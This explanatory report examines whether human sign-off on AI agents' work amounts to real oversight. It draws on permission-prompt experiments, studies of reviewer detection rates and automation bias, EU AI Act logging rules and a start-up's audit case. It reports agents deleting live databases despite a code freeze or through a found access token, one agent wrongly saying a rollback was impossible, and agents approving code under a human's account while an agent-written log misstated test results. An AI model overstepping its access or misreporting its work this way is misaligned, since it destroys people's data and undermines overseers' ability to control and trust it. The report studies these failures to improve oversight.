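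Comments can also make a review look more thorough than it was. Duma and colleagues' "human review" category includes remarks such as "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). Counting comments would give these the same weight as a detailed analysis of a security flaw.

Even a genuine review may leave the main claim about a change unchecked. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a pull request in which the agent Devin claimed to have cut a slow calculation for the scheduling service Cal.com from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds. Three minutes after the pull request appeared, one maintainer suggested a stricter limit for the new speed test. Another approved the change, and the first merged it 1.1 hours after it was opened. Two people paid attention to the change, but nobody reported repeating the measurement, so there is no record that either of them verified the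 claimed improvement.

Maintainers may also judge an agent by its reputation. In a sample of 1,262 attempts by agents to make software faster, Qi and colleagues found that acceptance rose with the agent's earlier record in the same repository, from about a third to 70%. They found no similar difference between changes that came with tests or measurements and those that didn't. Past success is a reasonable guide to reliability, but a reviewer who relies on it is no longer judging only the work in front of her. The pattern could also arise because some repositories have tasks that suit agents better.

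### How far this applies to hiring, insurance and finance

The broadest usage data on agents still comes mostly from coding. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's analysis of other companies' agents, while finance, sales, customer service and other business uses each made up at most a few percent.

Across all fields, 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The 73% is Claude's estimate of how often a person was involved, which does not show whether that person examined anything. Anthropic also could not see any later review in a customer's own systems, so the data could look the same whether a bank's staff checked every loan an agent recommended or none.

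The closest evidence on decisions about individuals concerns older tools. It comes from the ICO's findings on hiring managers and the reporting on Cigna's PxDx. In both settings, software sorted the cases before a person saw them, and people had little reason to reopen those marked for rejection.

A manager recruiting staff could easily use three of the developers' shortcuts. She could approve the agent's selection criteria and assume it had applied them correctly, skim its summary of each candidate, or trust its view of a foreign qualification she did not recognise. The fourth shortcut, relying on tests, has no equivalent in recruitment. Outsiders would also find it difficult to study her review, because only her employer is likely to have a record of which applications she opened, whereas anyone can inspect a public pull request.

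## Whether people who approve catch what is wrong

A recruiter may open all 400 applications and still miss a wrongful rejection. Researchers can measure how often reviewers miss faults by giving them work with a known fault and recording whether they approve it. Researchers also need to count how often reviewers reject good work, because a reviewer who rejected everything would never miss a fault.

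Few of these experiments involve a person approving an agent's finished work. Most test permission prompts or advice from simpler AI systems.

### A dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic published a controlled study of permission prompts in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the test was about approvals.

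Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. Claude Code's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

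If either a tester or the check could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than the check alone. The testers blocked 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. Six cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but some commands may have been hard for both to detect.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. Habit or fatigue could explain this decline, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may instead have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

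#### What a second reviewer would add

A company might respond by requiring two people to approve each command. If each misses 86.4% of dangerous commands and they judge independently, both will miss about 75% (0.864 × 0.864), so together they would catch about 25%. Matching the automated check would take about 15 independent reviewers.

Real reviewers would probably catch fewer than this calculation suggests, because colleagues tend to share habits. If both have learned to approve anything that begins with a familiar word, the second will miss the same commands as the first. A reviewer who knows that a colleague will also check may also take less care.

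#### How far the result can be trusted

The testers had no stake in the code, and a developer whose own customer database was at risk might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, while many real mistakes are harder to spot.

Anthropic does not report how often the testers or the check blocked safe commands in the experiment, so the 89% measures only part of the check's performance. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, so independent replication would be valuable.

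Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to be due to chance. It is good evidence that routine prompts are a weak safeguard, but weaker evidence about people who set aside time for one important decision. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. An AI model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A score of 7 meant serious damage, such as deleting rows from a live database.

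Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least this severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

This comparison comes from real work, but it was not a controlled experiment. Users had to choose auto mode at the time, and those who did may have been more skilled or had safer tasks. Some developers keep manual approval for work on live systems, where mistakes do the most damage. Manual sessions could therefore contain more serious harm even if people reviewed actions as well as the automated check did.

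The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged many harmless sessions in auto mode, auto mode's percentage would fall without any session becoming safer. A person also may not have seen every harmful action in a manual session, because many users had written rules that let whole classes of commands run without a prompt.

### Requests that look reasonable

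A reviewer can see a dangerous command in the approval prompt, but an agent can request approval for an action that looks acceptable unless she remembers what she originally asked for.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people who approve an AI agent's actions catch the wrong ones. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve or block each action individually blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task.

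They did much better than Anthropic's testers, but their task was easier in some ways. The prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were ones the task did not call for. Approving these extra actions was also not always a mistake, since a participant might have been happy for the assistant to take them. Of the 34 people in this group, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

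Sometimes the approval prompt does not contain the evidence a reviewer needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice data into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who does not know what the file contains.

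The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and varied what the approval screen showed:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
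| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information was associated with far fewer unsafe approvals and only slightly more refusals of legitimate requests. The benefit of rearranging the same facts is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the estimated reduction in unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points, but the data were compatible with no improvement. Each screen had only 20 participants. Real agents probably make unsafe requests much less than half the time, so reviewers at work may be less alert.

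Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, the rearranged screen did no better than the log, with seven unsafe approvals out of 30 for each.

### Biased advice in hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied decisions closer to those that the AI Act regulates. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, tested whether professionals would correct discriminatory advice. The study recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

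Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who, in an earlier research session, had added up numbers against the clock, as a stand-in for job performance, and had decided how much of a sum of money to return to a lender. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well.

One group of professionals chose without AI. A second saw recommendations from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality. A third saw recommendations from a "generic" system that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

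Professionals without AI tended to favour women. Those using the fair system showed no such tendency, while the generic system led its users to discriminate against women and Italians. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic one, so their oversight did not filter out the biased advice.

The professionals often rejected the AI's recommendations. Even when the AI graded one applicant two levels above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the recommendations. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their behaviour as "algorithm aversion", a tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals followed the generic system more often when its preferences matched their own.

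People in this experiment often disagreed with the AI, yet its bias still affected whom they chose. An employer would have had to compare the results for men and women to notice the bias. This is a problem for anyone who, like Hennis and IMDA, judges oversight by the number of overrides.

The warning is also relevant to the AI Act's provision on automation bias, because these professionals knew the system might lead them to discriminate and it still influenced them. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

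The experiment greatly simplified hiring. The interview score came from a questionnaire, and the job was adding numbers. Participants earned only a few euros and faced no discrimination claims. But they could compare two short profiles side by side, which a manager who sees only an agent's shortlist cannot do.

People sometimes resist AI advice less than this. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four were equally qualified, and the researchers simulated AI recommendations with different degrees of racial bias. Participants' choices tended to mirror that bias. In both experiments, people's choices moved toward the AI's bias.

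### Reviewing finished work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing end-of-task sign-off. It reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and works with files.

In one study, participants gave an AI agent tasks and checked its work. For example, they asked it how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six cases the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer.

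In another study, participants returned to tasks that the agent had already finished and decided whether its answers were correct. The researchers tried three ways of presenting the work:

| What the participant saw | Correct judgments of wrong answers | Correct judgments of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| A flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| A written explanation with links to evidence | 52% | 83% |
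| A checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% |

Each presentation came with different tasks, so some of the difference may reflect how hard the tasks were. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing output alone is not enough, but a record of reasonable-looking steps can make a wrong result more convincing.

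For the last study, the researchers built a new display around the checklist. Participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A company that measured only review speed and reviewers' confidence would have considered the new display a success.

Medical experiments have found similar problems among people with much more relevant training. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 study in which primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients. On average, they missed two thirds of the drafts that contained errors. The physicians were reviewing short texts in their own field and could correct each one before sending it, so they had several of the advantages that supporters of a final sign-off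 rely on.

Wrong advice can also mislead people who might have judged correctly without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

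The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Part of the gap exists because right suggestions helped. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a separate simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals, in which wrong advice reduced accuracy below the level people reached without AI.

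### What improves detection

#### Fewer approvals

The decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study suggests that people would catch more dangerous commands if they answered fewer prompts. But even early in a session, testers approved about five in six of them, so fewer prompts would not be enough.

Yan's experiment included a more direct comparison. For one group, an AI model approved eight of the 18 actions automatically and passed the other ten to a person, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants in this group spent an average of about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with eight seconds among people who answered all 18. Even so, they blocked 53.9% of the seven actions, no better than the other group's 59.6%. The session took about 11 minutes, so the experiment could not show what happens after hours of approvals.

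Yan also tested standing rules. A third group decided in advance whether the assistant could spend money, send or publish information, delete things and read private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They received fewer prompts than people who were asked to approve every action, but the share of unrequested activity they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were then asked about.

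In the group that wrote rules, people approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, so writing rules did not make them better at applying those rules. They felt as much in control as the other groups did. Yan added extra participants to this group after the initial random assignment, which weakens the comparison somewhat, but the result is still a caution for people who want to move oversight earlier.

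*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a similar result from a comparison of oversight strategies for agents that operate computers. The choice of strategy affected how many problematic actions people encountered more than it affected their ability to correct them. Reducing prompts may therefore help mostly because fewer bad actions reach a tired reviewer, and less because the reviewer becomes more attentive.

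#### Planted test cases

AESIA and Mitchell and colleagues both recommend including deliberate errors in what reviewers check. Anthropic's experiment is a practical model because it tested approvals by changing only the text of a prompt, without running anything dangerous. An employer could similarly add an invented, well-qualified applicant to a hiring agent's list of rejections, then remove that applicant before any email went out.

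Planted errors are a good way to measure detection. It is less clear whether they also improve it, since none of these experiments tested reviewers before and after a programme of planted errors. A handful of cases also gives only a rough estimate of one person's detection rate. If a recruiter catches eight errors out of ten, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 97%. Pooling a whole team's results would give a better estimate, though it could hide one very poor reviewer.

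#### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its answer before forming their own, a tendency called anchoring. Asking reviewers to decide first is meant to prevent this, and Green notes that it can improve decisions based on single predictions.

Reviewers can less easily form their own judgment first when they are checking an agent's work. A developer who wrote the whole program herself before reviewing the agent's version would have no reason to use an agent. But she could first write down what the finished program must do and which tests it should pass. A recruiter could rank 20 randomly chosen applicants before opening the agent's list, then look for large differences. These are reasonable extensions of the research, but the studies of agents described here did not test them.

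#### More time and better information

More time probably helps reviewers find errors, but the evidence is indirect. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the full log took more than twice as long as those who saw a short description, and approved fewer unsafe requests. They also had more information, so the extra time may not be why they approved fewer. More time also does not ensure that reviewers find errors. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study spent an average of five to nine minutes on each wrong answer, partly because they were thinking aloud, and still accepted many of them.

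The evidence that better information helps reviewers is somewhat stronger, especially when they can see the original instructions and the facts behind a request. Explanations of the AI's advice help less reliably because they can increase trust in wrong answers. Green warned of this, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports it.

#### Expertise and checks across many decisions

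Expertise offers some protection against automation bias. In a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports much less of it among the more advanced trainees, although the sample was small. Experienced readers also did better in the mammogram experiment, but even they were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong.

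A biased choice between two applicants can look reasonable by itself, so discrimination calls for a different kind of check. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a fuller report on their experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring the combined results of human and AI decisions. They also recommend having reviewers justify their overrides and showing them data on their own performance and biases. These proposals are reasonable given the findings, but the experiment did not test them.

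### From permission prompts to a final sign-off

None of the experiments on permission prompts measured how well people judge an agent's finished work, so the 13.6% catch rate for serious errors cannot be assumed to apply to a final sign-off. A person who approves one completed task has not clicked through 50 prompts beforehand, can see the result, and may be able to test it.

Her task is harder in other ways. Anthropic's testers had only the dangerous command to judge at that moment, whereas a fault in a pull request may be one line among thousands. The finished work may also look correct even though an earlier step broke the user's instructions, as with the invoice file.

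The studies of finished work are more relevant, but they are small and their detection rates differ. Physicians caught about a third of the faulty drafts, while people checking Magentic-UI's answers recognised between 39% and 65% of the wrong ones. If a hiring agent wrongly rejects 30 applicants, a reviewer who catches a third of these mistakes leaves 20 uncorrected, and one who catches two thirds leaves ten.

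To find out which of these reviewers it has, an employer would have to test her on the kind of work she signs off, with her usual time and information, and with errors rare enough that she does not expect one in every file. It cannot tell by counting her approvals or asking how confident she feels.

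## Whether an approval record shows that a person decided

An employer can test its reviewers, but a regulator or auditor usually arrives months later and has to work from records. A typical approval record contains an account name, a decision and a time. If an AI agent can use the account, the record is not reliable evidence that the account's owner looked at the work and accepted it, though most readers would infer that.

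Companies rely on approval records to prove separation of duties, the rule that the person who makes a change may not be the only one who approves it. The rule guards against fraud as well as mistakes. An engineer who wanted to hide a payment to himself in a company's software would have to get it past a colleague. A company that keeps its code on GitHub can enforce the rule by requiring an approval from an account other than the author's, but this works only if each account represents a different person.

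### The approvals at Bashi AI

In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) describes the case of Bashi AI, a London start-up where he is the technical lead. The company's software reads borrowers' confidential financial documents and drafts credit memos for funds, whose analysts make the lending decisions. Prospective clients wanted to know how Bashi AI protected their documents, so it was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside auditor examines a company's controls. Under SOC 2, a company is expected to authorise, test and approve software changes in a controlled way. A second person does not have to review each change, but Bashi AI chose to offer a second person's approval of each change as its evidence.

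The engineering team consisted of Manji and two engineers. Manji ran many sessions of Claude Code at once. Some wrote code, one reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals, and another did the merges. None of these agents had its own GitHub account, so they used Manji's. The engineers' agents used the engineers' accounts.

The team merged 786 pull requests between 21 July and 16 October 2026, and Manji links 657 of them to agents. The team's rule required an approval from someone other than the author and a passing run of the automated tests. At first, administrators could merge without the approval, and they usually did. Excluding routine updates by a bot, 103 of the 391 merges before 28 September met both conditions. The team enforced the rule without exceptions from 3 October, and all 263 merges into the main code after that date met it.

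Manji then searched the saved transcripts of his agents' sessions to find out how his account had given its approvals:

| Source of the valid approval | Account that opened the pull request | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's account | Manji's, operated by agents | 185 |
| An engineer's account | The other engineer's | 7 |
| Only Manji's account, through an agent | An engineer's, with signs of an agent's work | 57 |
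| Only Manji's account, through an agent | An engineer's, without such signs | 14 |

In 71 cases (27%), the only approval for the merge was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. GitHub recorded each one as an ordinary approval by Manji. In 57 of these cases, an agent had also worked on the change, but an auditor would see a change made by one person and approved by another.

Agents could also change the settings of the approval rule, because Manji's account had administrator rights.

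### Why nobody can tell who decided

Manji made some of the 71 decisions himself and had an agent pass them on. He left others to agents that he had told to review the code critically. Both methods produced the same record, and he kept no note of which he had used, so nobody can now work out how many of the decisions were his.

The transcripts help only a little, because they contain the agents' commands and an agent's preliminary review of the code, but no evidence of whether Manji read it. Most of the approvals went through a script that approved a pull request only if the latest version had passed its tests. Passing tests are useful evidence about the code, but the script could not check whether the change was a good idea.

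There is also no proof that a person decided on each of the other 192 merges. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers, and one engineer reported using agents to review code.

This uncertainty matters even if Manji was responsible for whatever his agents did in his name, because separation of duties depends on a second person's judgment as well as their name. If Manji left a decision to an agent, the engineer who submitted the change may have been the only person to consider it.

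By 16 October, 43 of the 71 changes had reached the live product, where Manji expects an auditor to examine them. He also expects the auditor to assume that he gave the approvals himself. He plans to disclose the agents' role and give them separate accounts before the audit, but three days later they were still using his account.

### What the engineers meant by "approve"

Manji asked the two engineers how they reviewed agents' work, including how far they agreed that they read and understood every changed line. One answered three out of five and the other four. The first described reading "a good part of the diff, but not every line". Review agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the review. The engineer then checked the agents' findings and decided whether to approve.

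By this account, a person made the decision, but mostly by checking what the agents had found. The engineer could easily miss a fault that the agents had missed.

Both engineers thought review mattered most when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or extreme values. The first engineer once found a test that failed in three of five runs on their own computer, although it had passed the automated checks. The team fixed the problem before merging.

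Other approvals took almost no thought. GitHub cancels an approval if the pull request changes afterwards, which happened 106 times from 28 September. In 29 of these cases, the change only brought the pull request up to date with the main code. The first engineer said that approving again took "close to zero effort" when the diff had not changed. That is reasonable, but anyone counting approvals would give these repeat approvals the same weight as a careful first review.

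The record can also misstate a decision that a person did make. On 16 October, the first engineer approved two pull requests on the condition that the team first fix a fault that could make a wrong figure look valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes went into the main code through Manji's account before anyone had fixed the fault. Manji concludes that reviewers should put conditions in a request for changes, because the approval rule doesn't depend on the text of an approval.

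A recruiter could approve an agent's shortlist on the condition that someone checks the applicants with foreign degrees. If the software records only the approval, the rejection emails go out without that check.

### How far the case applies elsewhere

Bashi AI is one small firm, and the period of full enforcement lasted two weeks. Manji studied his own team, chose which incidents to record and used AI to help analyse the data and write the paper. He also manages the two engineers, who may have been reluctant to criticise the process. However, his main finding is unflattering to him, and he checked 15 of the agent-submitted approvals by hand against the transcripts and confirmed them all.

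The 27% figure is weak evidence about other companies, since a firm whose agents have their own accounts might have no such approvals. But the underlying problem exists wherever an agent can act through a person's login. For example, if a recruiter lets an agent operate her account in the company's hiring software, every rejection will carry her name, whether or not she made the decision.

The consequences could be more serious in hiring, where how the law treats a rejection can depend on whether a person took a real part in it. An employer that can't tell the recruiter's decisions from her agent's would have a problem similar to Uber's in Amsterdam.

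### What the AI Act requires companies to record

The AI Act's logging duties would not have covered Bashi AI's coding agents, because writing software is not a high-risk use. Even for high-risk systems, the duties mostly concern the system's activity.

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must allow automatic recording of events throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and the deployer monitor the system. Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26(6)) must keep the logs they control, normally for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it.

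Among these provisions, only Article 12(3) requires the log to identify a human reviewer. It applies to remote biometric identification, and the log must cover:

- when each use started and ended;
- the database that the system searched;
- the input that led to a match;
- the people who verified the result.

Article 12(3) of the EU AI Act requires the log to identify the two people who must confirm a biometric match under Article 14(5). Where a police or border use is exempt from that check, Article 12(3) does not specify whether the log must still identify a single reviewer. Even when the log names both people, it does not prove that they checked the match carefully.

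A hiring agent's log could therefore contain every search and score without identifying who approved the rejections. Article 12(2) can sensibly be read as requiring a record of the approval. If the provider's main oversight measure is a recruiter's approval, the deployer can hardly monitor the system without knowing whether she gave it. But the text does not expressly require such a record.

AESIA (2025) recommends fuller records in its non-binding guide to logging. In its example of a system for promoting employees, the log includes the user who performed each action, assessors' notes and the reasons for each decision. In its example of an insulin system, the log includes doses and blood values but not the doctor's identity. The guide's general list includes the identity of "the user or system" that logged an event. This entry would distinguish a person from an agent only if the agent had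 its own identity.

How long records must be kept also matters. Claude Code deletes its transcripts after about 30 days, so Manji could not trace approvals from July and August. Keeping them for six months would have covered his whole study, but van Terheyden's insurance claim took longer than that to resolve.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties along with the other high-risk rules, but did not reword them. It lets the European Commission limit Articles 12 and 19 for AI in some regulated products if the law on those products gives equivalent protection. That power does not cover the deployer's duty in Article 26(6).

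### What better evidence would contain

IAPP suggests that companies document the named reviewer, the reviewer's authority, when the reviewer must intervene and who handles problems the reviewer escalates. These documents describe how oversight is supposed to work, which may differ from practice. The EDPS cites Robodebt, an automated scheme that Australia used from 2016 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments from welfare recipients. Staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but many processed them without proper review because their targets were based on volume.

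#### Separate accounts and approval rights

Giving each agent its own account would have shown whether Manji or an agent had submitted an approval at Bashi AI. But Manji points out that separate accounts are not enough on GitHub, because an agent with permission to open pull requests can also submit reviews. The approval rule must also count only approvals from people. Since September 2026, GitHub has allowed its own AI reviewer to give approvals that count towards the approval requirement.

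A person's approval should also go through a channel that no agent can use. Otherwise an agent may write the evidence about itself, and that evidence can be wrong. Bashi AI's change log, which agents helped to write, recorded four merges on 1 October as having passed their tests. Three had failed their tests, and the fourth had no test run that started before the merge.

These measures can show that a person pressed the button, but not whether the person thought about the decision, which is the point in dispute in the Cigna case.

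#### What the reviewer saw and for how long

*Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* gives the example of a clinician who overrides an AI system's confident recommendation. Six months later, the hospital may be able to prove that she overrode it, but not what information she had or which version of the model she was using. Royce Priem replies in the discussion that some of these facts are impossible to reconstruct afterwards, so the system has to record them at the time.

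In hiring, a saved copy of the recruiter's screen would show whether the recruiter had the full applications or only an agent's summary, but not whether the recruiter read what was displayed.

Review time is also weak evidence that a person decided. Software can measure how long a file was open, but the recruiter may have been away from the screen. A short review may also be adequate. The EDPS notes that confirming a photograph shows someone driving can take less time than judging whether the driver committed an offence. Review time is most useful in extreme cases, such as when someone approves a 60-page report two seconds after opening it.

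Written reasons are also weaker evidence that a person decided, now that agents can draft them. On 14 October, one of Bashi AI's engineers approved eight linked pull requests within ten minutes, each with a written review of at least 459 characters. Review agents draft such texts, so the length of a review is a poor guide to how much the engineer had read.

#### Rates of rejection and change

Hennis and IMDA both treat frequent agreement with an AI system as a possible warning sign. At Bashi AI, reviewers asked for changes to 2.7% of pull requests before 28 September and 5.2% afterwards. Manji concludes only that some reviewers objected, because the figures do not measure how closely anyone read.

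A low override rate may reflect good work or careless checking, but it can also mean that reviewers are not free to disagree. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. The EDPS reports that advisers had the authority to change a person's group, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this.

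A reviewer's override rate is harder to interpret when the number of decisions is small. If 2% of a hiring agent's rejections are wrong, a reviewer who catches every mistake will change nothing in about 13% of batches of 100 (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). In those batches, her record will look the same as that of someone who approved every rejection without reading it.

A high rate of disagreement can also mislead. The agent may be making poor recommendations, or the reviewer may be rejecting good ones. If an employer set a target for disagreement, reviewers could meet it by changing decisions at random.

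The employer therefore needs an estimate of how many mistakes there were to catch. AESIA's forced errors provide one in a test environment. For real decisions, a colleague could re-examine a random sample without seeing the first reviewer's conclusions. Suppose the recruiter changed one of 200 rejections. If her colleague finds that ten of the 200 were wrong, she missed at least nine. If the colleague finds only the one she corrected, her low rate of changes is consistent with careful review of good work. The colleague should read the original applications, because a misleading summary from the agent could cause both of them to miss the same mistake.

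## Whether approval comes while the outcome can still be changed

Even a careful, well-documented review can come too late to prevent a mistake. If an AI hiring agent emails rejections at midnight and an employee checks a sample the next morning, the employee may find errors, but the applicants will already have received the emails.

### Drafts and actions with immediate effect

Some of an agent's work affects nobody until a person approves it. A pull request, a report and a proposed list of refunds are all drafts in this sense, because a reviewer who refuses them leaves everything as it was. Other work takes effect as the agent does it, and a reviewer who objects afterwards has to repair the result:

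| What the agent has done | What a person can still do afterwards |
|---|---|
| Sent a message | Send a correction, although the recipient may have acted on the original |
| Spent money | Ask for a refund, which the seller may refuse |
| Deleted data | Restore a backup, if a recent one exists |
| Rejected an applicant | Reopen the application, if the job is still open and the applicant still wants it |

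Repairs often depend on other people's cooperation, whereas refusing a draft needs only the reviewer's decision.

Some immediate actions don't need a person's approval. The European Commission's draft guidelines exempt a system that only emails applicants to acknowledge their applications, because it has no influence on who gets the job. Nobody can unsend an acknowledgement, but a mistaken one does little harm, whereas a rejection email sent with the same technology ends the applicant's chance of the job.

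The design of the surrounding software often determines whether an action starts as a draft. Railway, which hosts other companies' software, lets customers collect changes, such as adding a service or removing a database, and review them together. The changes take effect only when someone deploys them. Railway also delays some deletions by 48 hours so that customers can cancel them, but this helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. In Baum and Laux's terms, a person is in the loop for the collected changes and on the loop for the delayed deletions.

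### A live database deleted during a freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a "code and action freeze", which was meant to prevent any changes to the live system, and had told the agent not to proceed without human approval. The agent still deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported.

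Approval at the end of the task would have come too late to save the database, because the agent deleted it during the task. Even the requirement for prior approval failed, because it was an instruction to the agent and did not remove its access.

Lemkin later recovered the data himself, although the agent had told him a rollback would not work. Most of the details come from his posts and from the agent's explanations, which are poor evidence of why it acted as it did. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data and said this "should never be possible". Among other changes, Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, which protects live data even if an agent ignores an instruction.

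A similar deletion in April 2026 shows how much the way an agent carries out an action can matter. Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, said that an agent in the coding tool Cursor was working in a test environment when it had a problem with its login details. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume on Railway, and about nine seconds later the company's live database was gone (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

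Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion. The agent instead used Railway's API, the interface through which programs send commands, which deleted volumes immediately. Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent had found an access token on the user's computer that gave access to the whole account. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API.

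Railway restored the data from its own backups, but PocketOS had suffered about 30 hours of disruption. Crane wants destructive actions to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a reply to a text message. Both cases suggest that a company should call an agent's work a draft only if the agent cannot put it into effect.

### An invented hiring case

Suppose that in early 2028, an employer receives 400 applications for one job. Overnight, a newly launched agent scores them and, by default, emails rejections to 380 applicants. In the morning, it gives a recruiter the other 20 applications and its reasons for choosing them. She has 90 minutes to approve or remove candidates. The agent has a log and a stop button, but she needs her manager's permission to reopen a rejected application.

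The recruiter has 4.5 minutes for each name on the list and no time for the other 380 applications. If the employer averaged her 90 minutes over all 400 applications, it would report 13.5 seconds each, although no person looked at most of them. Spending three minutes on every application would take 20 hours.

The agent is high-risk because it filters job applicants, and the recruiter's sign-off does not change that. Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* makes the same point about a similar case. The example here is set in 2028 because the high-risk rules for hiring apply from 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, has appeared so far. Arguments about oversight must therefore still rely mainly on the text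 of the law.

### Testing the sign-off clause by clause

The table gives the best argument on each side for the five abilities in Article 14(4), the deployer's staffing duty and the GDPR's test of human involvement:

| Requirement | Best argument that the sign-off passes | Best argument that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a): understand and monitor the system | She can open the log and trace how the agent reached any score | The run is over before she arrives, and her list omits 95% of the results |
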